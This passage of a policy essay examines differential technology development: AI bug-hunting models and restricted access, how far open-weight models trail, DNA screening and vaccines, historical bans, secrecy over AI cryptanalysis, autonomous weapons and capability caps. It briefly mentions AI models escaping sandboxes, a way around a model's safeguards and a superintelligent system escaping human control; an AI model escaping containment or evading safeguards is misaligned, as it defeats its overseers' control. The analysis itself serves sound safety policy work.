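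Some of the reports also wasted maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, checked 34 reports and decided that 19 didn't describe vulnerabilities. Another six were real but minor. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its reviewed findings are correct. The gap may arise partly because Anthropic now also sends unreviewed reports to maintainers who agree to receive them.

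VulnCheck thinks Anthropic exaggerated the danger, since attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws. But that is close to the usual rate. Figures from Moody's imply that the US government added about 240 flaws to its list of exploited ones in 2025, while researchers disclosed nearly 48,000. The low number could also mean that patches arrived in time, but two cases are too few to tell.

Defenders also learned that they could lose access suddenly. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company cut off all customers from both models that day to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials were apparently worried about a way around Fable's safeguards that the company considered minor. Mythos 5 was in use again by 21 August. The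 order didn't cover older models, so partners may have been able to keep using Mythos Preview.

In August Anthropic also began letting security companies build Mythos 5 into products that return only a patch or an alert, so the customer never gives the model instructions directly, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). This suits hospitals and utilities better, because they could benefit without having to guard a dangerous tool. The company also announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, though these can't pay volunteers for the time they spend checking patches. In October it merged its defender programmes into three tiers of access. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that experts still see repair as the bottleneck.

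### How long the lead lasts

A restricted model gives defenders a lead until attackers can get a similar model without safeguards. One way to estimate how long that lead will last is to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's later estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a newer open model, GLM-5.3.

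Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Four to seven months later falls between early August and early November 2026, so on this estimate the lead over open models has already ended. But AISI warns that its figures can't be used to predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that closed models made in April. In July, Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, scored 32.2% overall in a joint British and American cyber test, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The lead may therefore have lasted longer this time.

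Organisations that join late have less time. The same dates give a water company that gained access on 2 June between 66 and 158 days. If it repairs half of its remaining flaws every 107 days, the typical rate in the Moody's data, it will fix between 35% and 64% of the flaws it knew about at the start in that time.

The lag of open models is only a rough guide to how soon attackers will catch up. A government with its own AI programme could do so sooner, and criminals may find ways to misuse a closed model. Cost is unlikely to delay attackers much. AISI estimates that a long attempt at one of its simulated attacks cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model made less progress.

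Companies can renew defenders' lead by giving them each new model first. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, is better at finding flaws. Early access to a better model helps with flaws that older models can't find, but not with the thousands that defenders already know about and haven't fixed.

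Many attacks don't depend on the latest AI. Rapid7 saw AI in 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026 (Townsend 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). It may have missed some uses, since attackers don't disclose their tools. But a utility with a small budget probably gains more from installing updates promptly and securing its logins than from a model like Mythos.

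### Defending against disease

Biological defence also depends on what happens after the software has run. Screening DNA orders is the biological defence most like computer security. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Members of the main industry group do this voluntarily and say they account for about 80% of the market. Philanthropists have helped to pay for free screening software, so other companies can no longer give the price of software as a reason not to screen.

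AI threatens this defence and can also improve it. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that screening software often missed hazardous proteins that AI had redesigned. They told the makers of the software privately before publishing, much as security researchers do with flaws in code. After an update, the tools caught about 97% of the redesigned versions most likely to work. An update like this can spread quickly, but it doesn't help if a customer can buy from a supplier that doesn't screen.

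AI can also help people notice an outbreak sooner. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in a sample of sewage, and software can look for viruses that are new or spreading fast. SecureBio, an American nonprofit, runs such a programme largely on philanthropic money. If infections double every three days, an alarm raised three weeks earlier comes when there are 1/128 as many. But a better model hardly speeds up collecting the samples, running the sequencing machines, confirming the result or getting officials to act on it.

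Vaccines show the limits of software most clearly. In January 2020, Moderna finalised the design of its COVID-19 vaccine about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, received authorisation 326 days after publication. An AI system that designed a vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1% of that time. Trials took most of the 326 days, and factories then had to make enough doses.

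AI could save more time with an unfamiliar virus than with COVID-19, because nobody would know what a vaccine should target. With COVID-19, researchers had already studied related viruses. Researchers can also use AI to prepare vaccine designs for whole families of viruses before an outbreak, and to plan trials and improve manufacturing.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which governments and charities fund, wants the world to be able to make a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new threat. That requires prepared trial sites and factories ready to switch products. Governments have to pay for these years in advance, because nobody can build a factory in the few months it takes open models to catch up with closed ones. Britain's £100 million AI biosecurity laboratory and OpenAI's offer of GPT-Rosalind to vetted developers may lead to better designs, but factories will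 still be needed to make them.

Screening, sewage monitoring and spare factory capacity also mostly avoid the wider access to germs that American biodefence created after 2001.

### Unequal protection, gatekeepers and lessons for attackers

Critics can fairly object that differential access protects big companies first and may push attackers towards everyone else. Moody's warned in October that smaller companies could become more worthwhile targets as AI makes attacks cheaper (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Supporters can reply that big companies write the software that small ones use. Microsoft's products account for almost a quarter of the flaws on the US government's list of exploited ones, so Microsoft's repairs can protect many hospitals. But this only works for software that updates itself. A water company may have an old control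 system that no longer gets updates, so a fair programme would have to pay to replace some equipment.

The approach also gives a few organisations a lot of power. An AI company decides who gets protection, sells products to the same people, and can set terms for what they may say. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic initially bound its partners to confidentiality and later let them share what they found. The events of June showed that a government can also act as gatekeeper, with little explanation. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted the restrictions because the industry needed time to prepare. That is a good argument for a temporary restriction, but it weakens as similar models spread. Published criteria, an independent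 appeal and an end date would make such power easier to accept.

Buterin prefers defences that need no gatekeeper, such as masks and air filters, which people can use without passing a background check and which nobody can revoke. The nearest equivalent in software is code that developers have rewritten in a safer programming language or mathematically proved to be free of certain flaws. Once installed, it protects a small clinic and a bank equally well. By contrast, releasing a powerful tool for finding flaws to everyone also gives it to attackers. The two approaches can work together, with companies restricting access to the tool for a few months while funders pay for lasting protections that anyone can use.

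Defensive work can also help attackers. A published patch shows them where the flaw was, which puts organisations that haven't installed it in more danger than before. Withholding a finding is also risky, because someone else may discover the same flaw. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates among Anthropic's findings and thinks this becomes more likely the longer a finding stays undisclosed. If other defenders can find the flaw, attackers probably can too. Automatic updates reduce the problem by shortening the time between a patch's release and its installation. Where equipment can't update automatically, as in many water plants, a funder could pay for engineers to be ready to install the patch on the day it comes out.

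## Holding back dangerous capabilities

Slowing or withholding dangerous capabilities is the other half of differential technology development. A water plant that can't patch its old equipment, for example, would be safer if attackers got their tools later. In the timing model, halving the yearly hazard helped as much as bringing the defence forward by a year. But attempts to hold a technology back have a mixed record.

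### When bans hold

Bans are most likely to work under the three conditions from Sandberg's survey: the equipment is large and visible, demand is low, and a single authority decides and enforces the rules. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the rewards are high, or when there are many regulators and developers. Research and sales are easier to stop than the technology itself, because most researchers work openly in institutions that depend on grants, and companies avoid products that might get them sued. Criminals are harder to deter because they are already breaking the law.

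The ban on blinding lasers is a success. In October 1995 governments added a protocol to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon of military interest before anyone had used it in battle. Lasers can be small and easy to hide, which makes violations hard to detect, so low demand is probably the main reason the ban has held. Armies have other ways to disable a soldier, and despite the ban they have developed lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors.

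American controls on encryption exports in the 1990s met none of the conditions. The government worried about criminals and national security, so it made companies weaken the products they sold abroad, often to 40-bit keys. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student broke one in eight days. The controls also failed to contain strong encryption, because its source code could be printed as text. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, published its code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that about a third of secure websites still accepted the weak export keys, which attackers could exploit.

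Limits on federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research changed who paid for it and where it happened, but didn't stop it. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal money for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. In 2001 President Bush allowed federally funded work on existing stem cell lines, but only about 20 proved usable. Private research continued, and in 2004 Californians voted to spend $3 billion on stem cells over about ten years, or roughly $300 million a year. The National Institutes of Health was then spending about $24 million a year on human embryonic stem cells. A Japanese team also found a partial substitute by reprogramming adult cells to behave like embryonic ones.

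### Pausing research on dangerous pathogens

Research that makes pathogens more dangerous fits the pattern better. It needs specialised laboratories, few scientists want to do it, and the NIH pays for much of it. After the bird flu experiments of 2011, flu researchers voluntarily stopped this kind of work for about a year. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause affected about 20 projects, and officials later let roughly half continue. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such proposals. The reviewers saw only a handful of projects in the following years.

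In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", and an end to American funding for it in China, Iran and countries with weak oversight. The NIH then told scientists to suspend more than 40 projects, including some on tuberculosis. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the previous oversight policy, but the office missed the September 2025 deadline.

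These pauses stopped some experiments, but they show two weaknesses. Officials struggled to define the dangerous work, so they held up some research that many scientists considered harmless. Funding rules also apply only to people who want the funding. In 2022 a Boston University team combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an earlier strain of the COVID-19 virus. The university said it didn't need the NIH's approval because it had paid for the experiments itself. The 2025 order asked for a plan to cover privately funded research too, but doing so may require a new law.

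### Which AI capabilities fit the pattern

| Capability | Large, visible equipment? | Few people want it? | One point of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a leading general model | Yes, for now | No | Partly, because few companies make the chips |
| Running a copied open-weight model | No, for many models | No | No |
| Adapting a small biology model | No | No, because the same models help to design medicines | No |
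| Autonomous weapons | No, because cheap drones can carry the software | No | Partly, because each government controls its own army |
| Using AI to break encryption | Yes to find a weakness, no to use the finding | No | Partly, while only a few labs have good enough models |

Training a leading model is the best fit, since it takes a data centre that is hard to hide. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

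An estimate by Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), shows how quickly a fixed threshold could become outdated. They put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a lab that stayed under 10<sup>26</sup> operations could, two years later, train a model that would take 3.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations with today's methods. A regulator who wanted to hold ability constant would have to divide the limit by six every year:

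limit after t years = 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 6<sup>t</sup>

After four years the limit would be about 7.7 × 10<sup>22</sup>. One server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of its top speed, could reach that in about nine months. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the trend could slow and some of the gains may work only in very large training runs. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Controls on chips could therefore delay a dangerous capability, probably by years at most, but are unlikely to hold it back permanently.

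Controls on data centres also matter much less once somebody publishes a model's weights, so any filtering of its training data has to happen before then.

### Keeping code-breaking discoveries secret

AI labs can also build a capability and keep its discoveries to themselves. The most important current example is in cryptography. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The labs hadn't broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it.

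Accounts of the companies' response differ. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who say that all three paused at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). One of them said that Anthropic had been on hold since October. VandeHei says it's unclear whether every lab complied. A joint statement of 5 December from Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) did not announce a pause. The companies said that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

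Anthropic had been more open when nothing in use was at risk. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), saw this as an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing which new algorithms to trust.

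Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing weaknesses in systems people use, but objects to slowing the research itself. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of labs. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, similarly told Reuters that "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Goldwasser also argues that people should trust a cipher only if it has survived serious attempts to break it.

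Suppose a research group withholds a weakness it has found in an encryption method, and ten other groups each have a 2% chance of finding it in any month. The chance that none of them finds it is about 30% over six months (0.98<sup>60</sup>) and about 9% over a year. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, so even a few months of secrecy could help them. US federal systems have until 2030, and at these rates another group would almost certainly have found the weakness by then. Withholding a finding therefore protects people only if they use the time to replace the weak encryption.

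During a pause, the labs can't find the next weakness or warn anyone about it. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If a Chinese lab kept working on the same problems, a two-month pause would use up about two-thirds of that lead. The best argument for pausing is that spies can't steal a discovery the labs haven't made. It is stronger if the labs' security is poor and foreign labs are far behind, but outsiders can't easily judge either condition.

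According to Reuters, the NSA is now considering broader rules that could require US security clearances for sensitive work, limit what commercial users can do, and let the agency see significant findings first. Some foreign cryptographers might then lose access to their own research. The NSA would also have a conflict of interest, because its job includes breaking other countries' codes and it might prefer to leave some weaknesses unfixed.

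This kind of secrecy has a precedent. Since 1952, American officials have been able to keep patents secret when publication would harm national security. Sandberg finds that these secrecy orders seem to have kept inventions out of the public domain, but also that they reduced later inventions based on the secret ones, even after officials lifted the orders.

Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to check what AI companies are doing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an independent evaluator, had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers. That may well be true, but the redactions mean readers have to take more of METR's conclusions on trust.

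### Restricting autonomous weapons

Governments can also forbid some uses of a capability without restricting the capability itself. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussions between governments, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. Experts now have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), but governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

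The talks grew out of the convention that also produced the ban on blinding lasers, but demand for autonomous weapons is much higher than it was for those lasers. A drone that can finish its attack alone still works when the enemy jams its radio link. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included a separate line for autonomous systems for the first time, at $13.4 billion. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the new command to begin operating by October 2027.

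It would also be hard to check whether countries were obeying a ban. Inspectors can count drones, but a software update might turn a remotely piloted one into an autonomous one. Sandberg contrasts chemical weapons, which have a fairly effective enforcement organisation, with biological weapons, which have a treaty and a strong taboo but no such body. A treaty on autonomous weapons could easily end up with no enforcement body either, and with a weaker taboo.

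Narrower limits have a better chance of being agreed and kept. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader is likely to want a machine to make that choice, so they gave up little by agreeing and have a strong reason to keep the promise, even though it is hard to verify.

### Capping general capability

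Some proposals would limit how capable AI becomes in general. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want labs to agree on those limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

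A limit like this needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training:

perplexity = exp(L)

where L is the average of −ln(p), and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, and a better model would have a lower score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who doubts that this is exactly the right measure but prefers it to computing power alone, because it also reflects gains in efficiency.

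Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures in response and is eager to collaborate, but points to several drawbacks of perplexity as a measure. It does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how well they attack software. Labs could also game the measure, and a limit based on it would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

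The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. The bill, which hasn't become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A *Reason* magazine article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), objects that it would cover existing systems. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

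A general cap does not steer by sector, because it applies to the base model before anyone has decided what to use it for. An AI scientist for cancer research and an AI that breaks into power stations would face the same limit. Officials wouldn't have to tell good uses from bad ones in advance, so the first two premises of the steering argument would no longer matter. But patients may wait longer for treatments that only a more capable model could find. Narrow tools such as the mammogram reader could continue much as before.

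A general limit on AI development can still treat sectors differently through exemptions. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the computing power that companies use to improve AI. They would exempt narrow safety work and narrow product development, but suggest dropping either exemption if it makes the rule too hard to apply. With an exemption in place, a company could relabel general research as work on a medical product. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as dangerous than miss work that speeds up AI.

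A cap would also need reliable information from inside the labs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to check such figures. Getting the same access to every leading lab in the United States and China would be much harder, and a cap that only some labs obeyed might only change which labs were ahead.

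### Speeding up or slowing down

Forethought includes slowing risky AI in its portfolio but considers it less promising and less neglected than speeding up protective applications. Such slowing meets resistance, and if a campaign persuades one investor to avoid a dangerous project, another may step in because the rewards are large.

People who favour slowing AI reply that protective tools can't be enough if the same research also helps attackers, or if the defence takes too long to build and install. The timing model can show what each side has to assume. Let s be the number of months by which a project brings the defence forward, and k the number of months by which the danger comes forward for each of those months. Let d be the number of months by which a restriction delays the danger, and m the number of months the defence slips for each of those months, since defenders often use the same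 models. The window of danger then shrinks by

speeding up: s × (1 − k)

slowing down: d × (1 − m)

For example, a project that brings the defence forward by six months shortens the window by 4.8 months if k is 0.2, but by only 1.2 months if k is 0.8. A restriction that delays the danger by three months shortens the window by two months if m is one-third. With these numbers, speeding up the defence shortens the window more than the restriction does as long as k is below two-thirds. For training radiographers or installing patches, k would probably be well below that level, while for training a stronger coding model it might be higher.

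Supporters of speeding up defences therefore have to assume that spillover is modest and that money can bring the defences sooner. The second assumption is doubtful where the slow part is a vaccine trial or the replacement of thousands of old control systems. If the danger would arrive two years before the defence, and funding can bring the defence forward by six months at most, only delaying the danger can close the other 18 months. Against a superintelligent system that escapes human control, better safety research may be the only defence to speed up.

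Supporters of slowing down have to assume that the restriction holds in every country and company that matters, and that it delays defenders less than attackers. They also need people to use the delay, because a one-year pause does little for a water company that keeps postponing its repairs.

Forethought's point about resistance has weakened in 2026, because leading AI companies are asking for shared limits themselves. But established companies may gain from rules that hold back newcomers, so their support doesn't prove the limits are wise. Canada, for example, banned margarine for more than half a century, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for the ban.

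Speeding up defensive technologies can meet resistance too. Sandberg warns that differential technology development will fail where people see the situation as zero-sum. A grant for pathogen monitoring takes little from anyone else, but if a government reserves scarce AI chips for defenders, other developers have to train smaller models or wait.
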